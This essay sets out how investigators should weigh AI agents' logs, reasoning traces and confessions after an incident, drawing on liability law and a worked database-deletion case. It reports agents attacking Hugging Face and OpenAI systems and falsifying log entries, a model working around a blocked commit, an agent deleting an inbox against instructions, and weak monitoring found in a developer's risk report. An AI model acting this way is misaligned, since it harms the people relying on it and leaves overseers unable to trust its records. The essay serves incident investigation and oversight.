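Suppose the camping company brings a $1 million claim against the firm that sold it the agent, and the seller keeps the agent's logs on its own servers. With complete logs, courts would find the seller at fault in 30% of such cases, so the seller would pay $300,000 per case on average. If the logs are too poor to pass a reliability test and the camping company has no other proof, the claim fails, and the seller pays nothing and has also saved the cost of good logging.

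The calculation changes if a court may presume the product was defective when usable logs are missing. These figures are invented and assume the seller cannot rebut the presumption.

| How often courts presume a defect when usable logs are missing | Average cost with good logs | Average cost with bad logs |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $300,000 | $0 |
| In 20% of cases | $300,000 | $200,000 |
| In 50% of cases | $300,000 | $500,000 |

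Keeping good logs is financially worthwhile for a seller only if the presumption applies in more than 30% of cases, and the threshold is somewhat higher if good logging is expensive. Sellers that expect to be at fault more often need a stronger presumption to persuade them, so a weak one has the least effect on the firms whose behaviour most needs to change.

Real companies have other reasons to keep logs. Engineers need them to fix faults, and a seller that is not at fault wants to prove it. I doubt many firms deliberately log badly. It seems more likely that a firm would keep putting off an expensive logging project because nothing bad happens when it does.

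A court could reduce the incentive by requiring the seller to prove that its log was reliable before using it in its own defence, while letting the camping company use the same log against the seller without that proof. The log could still be wrong, and the agent may have falsified the entry, as some of OpenAI's agents did. But the seller is in a much better position than its customer to show what went wrong.

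### Duties to keep records and penalties for losing them

The simplest remedy is to require companies to keep logs, as the EU's AI Act will do for those that supply or use high-risk systems, such as systems used in hiring, credit and policing. Lawmakers have postponed the start of these duties for many such systems from August 2026 to December 2027 or August 2028. An agent that tidies a rental firm's databases would probably not count as high-risk, so these provisions would not require anyone to keep its log.

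The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A person who presents enough evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the maker fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the maker proves otherwise.

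A court can only order a company to produce evidence that it has, so it cannot order disclosure of a log that was never made. The directive partly closes this gap by also presuming a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. Its preamble gives the example of a product that lacks the logging equipment the law requires. A high-risk system with no logger could therefore be presumed defective once the AI Act's duties begin. Other agents may not be subject to any logging requirement.

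Claimants have another route when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. If they show that a defect is likely, or that it probably caused the harm, the court must presume that point. This could help someone injured by an AI agent whose workings even its developer cannot explain. It would not help the camping company, because the directive allows only individuals to claim and excludes damage to data used for professional purposes.

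Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, US federal courts can punish a party that loses electronic information it should have preserved because it was involved in a lawsuit or could foresee one. If the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the information, and it can't be restored or replaced, the judge may order measures to make up for the harm to the other side. The judge may tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable to the party that lost it, or decide the lawsuit against that party, only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information.

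Suppose the seller's software deletes reasoning traces after 30 days, and the seller doesn't turn this off when the camping company threatens to sue. The seller has probably failed to take reasonable steps to preserve the traces. Losing its copy of the delete command may not matter, because the cloud provider has a record of the request, but nothing can replace the reasoning trace. Even so, the judge will not tell the jury to assume that the trace would have hurt the seller's case unless the seller meant to destroy it.

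The intent requirement makes sense if the only question is what the lost record contained. Suppose sellers at fault lose their logs in 40% of cases and other sellers in 10%. A missing log is then 4:1 evidence of fault. If carelessness causes all the losses, both groups may lose logs equally often, and the ratio is 1:1. The rule's official note similarly explains that lost information might have favoured either side. But a penalty can still be worthwhile at 1:1, because it gives companies a reason to take more care next time. Rule 37(e) gives careless companies little such reason, and it gives none to a company that never recorded the information.

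### When the company decides who may look

Most of these remedies are available only to people who can go to court. The researchers who studied the attack on Hugging Face had no power to demand access, so it depended on terms that OpenAI accepted.

Wijk and colleagues set out the terms of their investigation. It covered 26 June to 13 July 2026 and excluded earlier incidents during training, the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and how OpenAI conducted its own investigation. OpenAI also limited how much raw reasoning they could publish. Their private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages, but the public one could include only 30, so they paraphrased others and labelled the paraphrases. OpenAI commented on emphasis and tone as well as accuracy, and the researchers made some changes in response.

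A paraphrase is harder to check than a quotation, particularly where motive depends on an agent's choice of words. The researchers partly addressed this by stating at the front of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. Readers have to take their word for this, but the statement is much better than undisclosed redactions.

Critics thought the investigation was far too small and narrow. They objected that it could not address why the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a broader pattern, or what the agents would have done in slightly different circumstances. The researchers could not query the internal model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. That may have been prudent, but it meant nobody could rerun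 the agent.

Some critics went further and said that a report OpenAI could edit was not independent in any useful sense. OpenAI controlled the redactions, supplied the computing credits and would decide whether to invite the researchers back. On this view, the researchers might soften their wording without anyone ordering them to.

The report concedes part of this. It says that concern that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in affected judgements made in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its substantive conclusions. It also notes that OpenAI first planned two days on its premises, then invited the visitors back twice after they complained about gaps in the data. The fuller set of transcripts came from those later visits. A company intent on hiding the attack would be very unlikely to have invited them back.

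I find the critics' objections to the report's scope more persuasive than their objections to its findings. The researchers published their doubts and error estimates, and nothing they reported makes OpenAI look especially good. But however careful their work on the agreed dates was, it can't show what happened outside them. I would treat the report as good evidence on the questions it covers and draw no conclusions from what it leaves out.

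METR's October 2026 review of a risk report by Anthropic is a clearer example of withheld records changing a conclusion. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

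METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone with only the public report could have weighed every item in it correctly and still overrated the monitoring, with no way of noticing the mistake. METR could at least tell readers whether the missing examples made the monitoring look stronger or weaker, without publishing them. Such a statement is worth asking for whenever a company has a good reason to keep records confidential, provided that someone other than the company chooses which records the outside reviewer sees.

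## What should a threshold ask of each kind of record?

An investigator who has obtained an agent's records must decide what each one can be used to prove. They could apply the same test to every record, test none of them, or apply a stricter test when a record is used to support a claim that is harder to prove. The last approach suits the database case best. It lets the investigator use an untested confession to look for better evidence, but not to conclude that the agent knew it was breaking a rule.

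### Three designs

A single test for every record will be too strict for some or too lenient for others. If the investigator requires a known error rate, as PCAST did for forensic methods, they would have to set aside the cloud provider's log, the best record in the case, because nobody has measured how often that server drops an entry. If the investigator requires only authenticity, all five records could pass, including the AI-written summary.

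Having no test takes little work and keeps every useful record, but the investigator then has to discount each one correctly. If an investigator starts from even odds and treats a confession worth 1.5:1 as worth more than about 2.3:1, the confession does more harm than good.

Under a test that depends on use, the same record can face three different standards:

- An investigator may use any relevant record as a lead, even one that somebody may have forged.
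- To support a finding about what happened, a record must be authentic, and someone must have checked it for changes, gaps and false entries as far as the finding requires.
- To support a finding about why the agent acted, a model's words must also depend on the state they describe. Someone can show this with tests on known cases, or with independent evidence about the same point.

| | One strict test | No test | Test by use |
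|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log | Out until someone measures its error rate | In | In after a check for gaps |
| Later statement | Out | In | Lead only, until someone tests it |
| Main risk | Losing good evidence | Overrating bad evidence | Letting a lead slip into a finding |
| Work before the first finding | Most | Least | Depends on the finding |

Parts of this third design come from published proposals. According to *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, a record can establish a finding only if it labels the event in the terms that matter and contains the relation on which the finding depends. For the camping company, the log would have to identify the deleted database as the live one and show that the prohibition was in the model's input when it issued the command. A record that meets neither condition still "can raise a suspicion." The conditions are only a minimum, since a well-labelled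 record can be false. The paper describes a plan to test them on three panels of experts but reports no results yet.

Zhao would have an auditor fix the exact claim, the period, the records, who writes them and the decision rule before reaching a verdict of "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable". In Zhao's invented example, a firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. One email shown to have gone out without approval contradicts the claim, even if other records are missing. Supporting the claim requires evidence that the records cover every such email. The firm lost the approval server's log for the hour when one of the emails was sent, while moving data, so the auditor must answer "undecidable" and name the missing log.

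AI Investigations' *Open resources for investigating AI incidents*, a website for practitioners, treats an agent's statements about itself as "artifacts, not testimony". ASIS International's *How to set up your reasoning forensics black box* takes nearly the opposite view. It proposes an unalterable log of an agent's reasoning that would let investigators "audit an agent's intent", but preventing changes to the log would not make its contents accurate.

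None of these proposals sets a separate standard for each of the three uses. The separate standards, the table of records below and the worked findings are this report's synthesis, and nobody has tried them on a real incident.

Any threshold contains value judgements, and technical wording can hide them. Requiring a finding to be more likely than not treats a false accusation as no worse than a missed one. Choosing the categories involves value judgements too. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating models' motives, calls a harmful act misalignment if the model knew it was violating the user's intent, and a mistake if it did not realise it was causing harm.

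One of the essay's cases shows how hard it can be to apply that distinction. Researchers asked a model, Kimi K2 Thinking, to add an automatic check to some code and commit a file, but existing errors blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, the model worked around the block instead of fixing the errors. It did so less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. It did not hide the workaround from review when the researchers gave it the chance. They concluded that the shortcut was deliberate but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and they warned that their test for concealment could have missed it. An investigator who must choose between "mistake" and "knowing breach" could not easily classify this behavior. A threshold can't remove such choices, but the investigator can write them down before seeing the results.

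### How courts treat confessions

American criminal law has long set a threshold for what a confession made outside the trial can prove. A jury may hear the confession but generally cannot convict on it alone.

In *Opper v. United States* (1954), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a supplier whose goggles the U.S. Air Force had rejected for its survival kits. An Air Force employee named Hollifield urged the Air Force to reconsider, and it reversed its decision. Opper told the FBI that he had given Hollifield $1,000 in cash and later another $200, but insisted that the money was a loan. He denied the crime but admitted the payments, which the prosecution needed to prove.

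The Court required "substantial independent evidence which would tend to establish the trustworthiness of the statement". This evidence did not have to prove the crime by itself. A phone call from Hollifield's home, a $1,000 cheque and a plane ticket in Hollifield's name supported Opper's account of the payment. They did not show that Hollifield had done anything in return, which the prosecution had to prove separately. It did so, and the Court upheld the conviction.

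The U.S. Supreme Court's *Smith v. United States* (1954), decided the same day, applied the rule to tax evasion. Smith had signed a list of his assets that implied he owned little at the end of 1945. The prosecution needed this to be true, because otherwise old savings might have explained his later wealth. A government agent testified that Smith had earned $40 a week in a shop, but the agent had learned this from Smith. The Court held that these earlier statements needed support too. Smith's tax returns supported them, and the returns and statements together supported his list.

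The Court distrusted confessions because police may have forced them, a suspect under strain may be confused, and some people confess falsely without any pressure. Courts have experience with such confessions that the average juror lacks. But the Court warned that the rule should not restrict jurors more than the danger justifies. In a later case quoted by the legal research service Alexi, an appeals court said the rule serves a "gatekeeping function".

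### Where the comparison with a model breaks down

Much of this also applies to the model's statement "I knew I was not allowed to do that". The model made it after the event, to someone who already suspected the model, and few investigators know how often models confess falsely. The Court applied the rule to excuses as well as admissions, so an investigator who demands support for the confession should also demand it for an excuse such as "This looks like an old test copy".

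*Opper* distinguishes statements made before a crime, which lack the weaknesses of later ones. That favours the reasoning trace, although a statement's timing doesn't prove it true. In *U.S. v. Irving*, a 2005 case that Alexi quotes, a separate opinion notes the majority's view that the defendant's journal was not self-corroborating. Some evidence suggests that agents treat their reasoning differently from their actions. Wijk and colleagues found that the OpenAI agents who wanted to falsify their tool calls didn't seem interested in manipulating their reasoning, even though a grader with the full transcript could have read it. That is mildly reassuring about those agents, but it doesn't show that their reasoning was complete.

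The comparison fails because correct details are weaker evidence when they come from an agent than when they come from a suspect. If a suspect describes a murder weapon that the police never mentioned, the suspect was probably there. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90% of guilty suspects and 10% of innocent ones could supply such a detail. A correct detail then favors guilt by 9:1. But an agent questioned about a deleted database usually has the log in front of it and can take the details from there. If 95% of agents can give the right time and command whether or not they knew about a prohibition, the ratio is 1:1, and correct details are no evidence that the agent knew.

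So an investigator can't support the confession by showing that the database disappeared at 14:07. The supporting evidence has to concern what the agent knew. Similarly, in *Opper*, proof of a payment was not proof of a favour in return.

Rerunning the agent can provide some of that evidence, an option no court had with Opper.

### A threshold for each record

The table applies the test by use to the five records in the database case. "Excluded" means the person who decides the finding doesn't see the item. "Lead only" means investigators may follow it up but the finding can't rely on it. A forged record fails every row, though the forgery may itself be worth investigating.

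| Record and the point it should prove | Threshold question | Proof that would answer it | Doubts left to weight | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's log: a request with the agent's key deleted the live database | Did the provider's logging work that afternoon? | A file direct from the provider, and known requests that appear in it | A clock a few seconds out | Usable with a stated limit, for entries that another record confirms |
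| Agent's own log: what the model received and what it sent | Could the agent alter the log, and is it complete around 14:07? | A copy beyond the agent's reach, and a match with the provider's requests | Gaps at unrelated times | Usable with a stated limit, for the parts that match |
| Reasoning trace: the agent took the live database for a test copy | Is this the original text, and does anything besides the model's words support it? | What the agent had just read, and reruns with that text changed | How closely the reruns match the original | Lead only |
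| Later statement: the agent knew of the prohibition | Do agents that never received the prohibition confess less often? | The same question put to many agents, with and without the prohibition | Small differences in wording | Lead only |
| AI-written summary: the agent acted knowingly | Has anyone tested this system on this kind of question? | Results on incidents with known answers, as the Rule 707 redraft would ask | Emphasis and minor omissions | Excluded, since the other four records are available |

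For the agent's log, an investigator also has to ask what its designers meant it to record. ComplexDiscovery gives the example of software that logs one request in 100, which is a sensible way to monitor a busy system but can't prove that a particular request never happened.

Vispute and Kadam suggest checking whether the aims an agent states in its reasoning trace match its actions, for example whether agents that say they will rule out a network fault go on to run the network checks. Frequent failures are a reason to distrust an agent's traces, but passing shows only that the agent tends to do what it writes.

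All this takes time, and an investigator may have only hours. But an engineer can revoke an agent's access key on suspicion alone, without waiting for a finding. AI Investigations advises revoking a harmful agent's credentials first, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as a last resort, because stopping an agent can destroy evidence. According to The Decoder, METR also suggests narrower early investigations that would establish basic facts sooner. These could cover what happened and leave the agent's motive open.

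Under Rule 104(b), a judge can also admit evidence on the condition that further proof of its relevance comes later, and Furman's committee would keep that power. A company that marks its early findings as unvalidated should also set a date for checking them. Otherwise, a provisional finding can become permanent without being tested.

### The database case with sound logs

Suppose the provider's log contains 23 requests made with the agent's key between 13:57 and 14:10, and the agent's log contains all 23. Checking every request in that period is better than sampling the whole day. If the investigator had sampled 40 of the day's requests and found all of them in the agent's log, that log could still be missing about 7% of the day's entries, possibly including the important one.

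Both logs record the same delete command, and a stored copy of the agent's log shows that nobody has changed that log. The copy also shows that the words "touch nothing else" were in the text the model received just before the deletion. At 14:06, the agent had opened a list in which the live database appeared as "old-test-copy". The provider confirms that this was the database's name.

The investigator now has evidence from outside the model that supports the trace. To test the trace further, an engineer restores the agent's files and conversation as they stood at 14:06, with a harmless copy of the database. The agent deletes the copy in 124 of 200 runs. When the engineer changes only the copy's name, to "customers-live", the agent deletes it in 6 of 200. An agent that had recognised the database as live and didn't care would probably have deleted it about as often under either name.

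The confession is weaker evidence. A tester asks 200 agents that received the prohibition why they ignored it, and 162 say they knew they weren't allowed to delete the database. Asked the same question, 150 of 200 agents that never received the prohibition give the same answer. The ratio is 81:75, or about 1.1:1, and the difference could easily be chance, so the confession remains only a lead. The summary is excluded because nobody has tested the summarising AI on such cases.

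The investigator can conclude that the agent deleted the live database, probably because it mistook the database for a test copy. The reruns measure how the model tends to behave and can't show exactly what happened inside it at 14:07. But they reproduce the text the model was reading and are consistent with both the log and the trace.

### The same case with four minutes missing

Suppose the agent's computing environment reset itself, and the agent's log has nothing from 14:04 to 14:08. The provider's log is intact. A separate monitoring tool kept the sentence about the old test copy, but not what the model had been reading. The investigator also can't establish what the database was called that afternoon, because an engineer renamed it during the recovery and nobody recorded the old name.

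The provider's log still proves that a request with the agent's key deleted the database. It also records that the request came from the address of the agent's machine. The investigator can report both facts, stating that the agent's own record of the command is missing.

The missing minutes matter much more for the agent's motive. The instruction was in the conversation at 14:03, but the software may have shortened the conversation and dropped the instruction before 14:07. This is also the usual explanation for a real incident in February 2026, when an OpenClaw agent deleted much of a Meta researcher's inbox despite an instruction not to act. AI Investigations notes that this explanation is the operator's own reconstruction and that nobody else has examined it.

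Reruns don't solve the problem, because the engineer has to guess what the agent had read. If the engineer shows the agent a database called "old-test-copy", the agent deletes it in 62% of runs. If the engineer shows the agent a page of current customer orders, the agent deletes the database in 3%. Each result depends on the guess, so neither can support the trace.

| Question | Sound logs | Four minutes missing |
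|---|---|---|
| What deleted the database? | A command from the agent | A request from the agent's machine, with its key |
| Had the prohibition reached the model? | Yes, it was in the text for that step | It had by 14:03, but may have been dropped by 14:07 |
| Why did the agent delete it? | Probably because it mistook the database for a test copy | Undetermined, though the trace suggests a mistake |
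| Did it knowingly break the rule? | Probably not | Undetermined |

Without a threshold, an investigator with the incomplete log would have one sentence suggesting a mistake, and a confession and a summary suggesting disobedience. The investigator could easily count this as two pieces of evidence against one, even though the summary only repeats the confession.

A finding of "undetermined" doesn't mean the agent is safe. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that a simple block on destructive commands may be enough for a confused model, but that a model deliberately subverting its controls will find a way around the block. If its logs were sound, the camping company could just rename its databases and require a person to approve deletions. Because the logs have a gap, it should do both and also restrict the agent's access until it has ruled out deliberate subversion. It should also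 move the log somewhere a reset can't erase it.

### Who runs the test

As in court, the party that wants to rely on a record should have to show that it meets the threshold. In an AI company's own inquiry, this means the company must test its records even if nobody objects to them. Its engineers have access to the model and can start immediately, but they may prefer a particular result. An outside evaluator could choose the test cases and keep the correct answers secret while the engineers run the agents.

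Different people should test the confession and decide the finding, and the one who decides should read the logs first. A small firm may have only one engineer, who has probably read the confession already. That engineer can ask someone outside the firm to reach a finding from only the records that passed, without seeing the rest. If their findings differ, the engineer has to explain the difference without using the confession. This won't fully remove the confession's influence, but it lets a reader compare the two findings.

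Test results go out of date when a company changes the model or its instructions, so it makes more sense to keep the test than the score. The company can save the 400 cases and rerun them after each change, and investigators should never automatically admit a new model's statement based on an old result. Retesting doesn't work if the company withdraws the model after an incident, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The investigator must then leave the motive open unless other evidence settles it.

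### Recording a ruling and reopening it

A ruling can be short. For the confession, it might read: "The later statement, made at 18:32, was offered to show that the agent knew of the prohibition. It may be used only as a lead, because agents without the prohibition confessed in 150 of 200 tests, and agents with it in 162." The entry should also include the model version, the date, the tester's name, the location of the test files, and what would change the ruling, such as a test that separates the two groups better.

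Each finding should then list the records it relies on. If the investigator later discovers that somebody altered the agent's log, readers can see that the finding of a mistake depends on that log and the finding about the provider's request does not.

The Hugging Face investigation shows why rulings need to stay open to revision. Wijk and colleagues initially took "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the message board, for a phase of one of the agents' projects. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was an agent's name, usually that of an agent that had organised much of the work. They revised their report after each return visit.

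The camping company should likewise reopen its finding if a backup of the missing four minutes is found. The investigator would check the backup as strictly as the original log, then check whether the model's input included the prohibition and the database's name. If it included both, the engineer can rerun the agent without guessing, and the trace may then pass.
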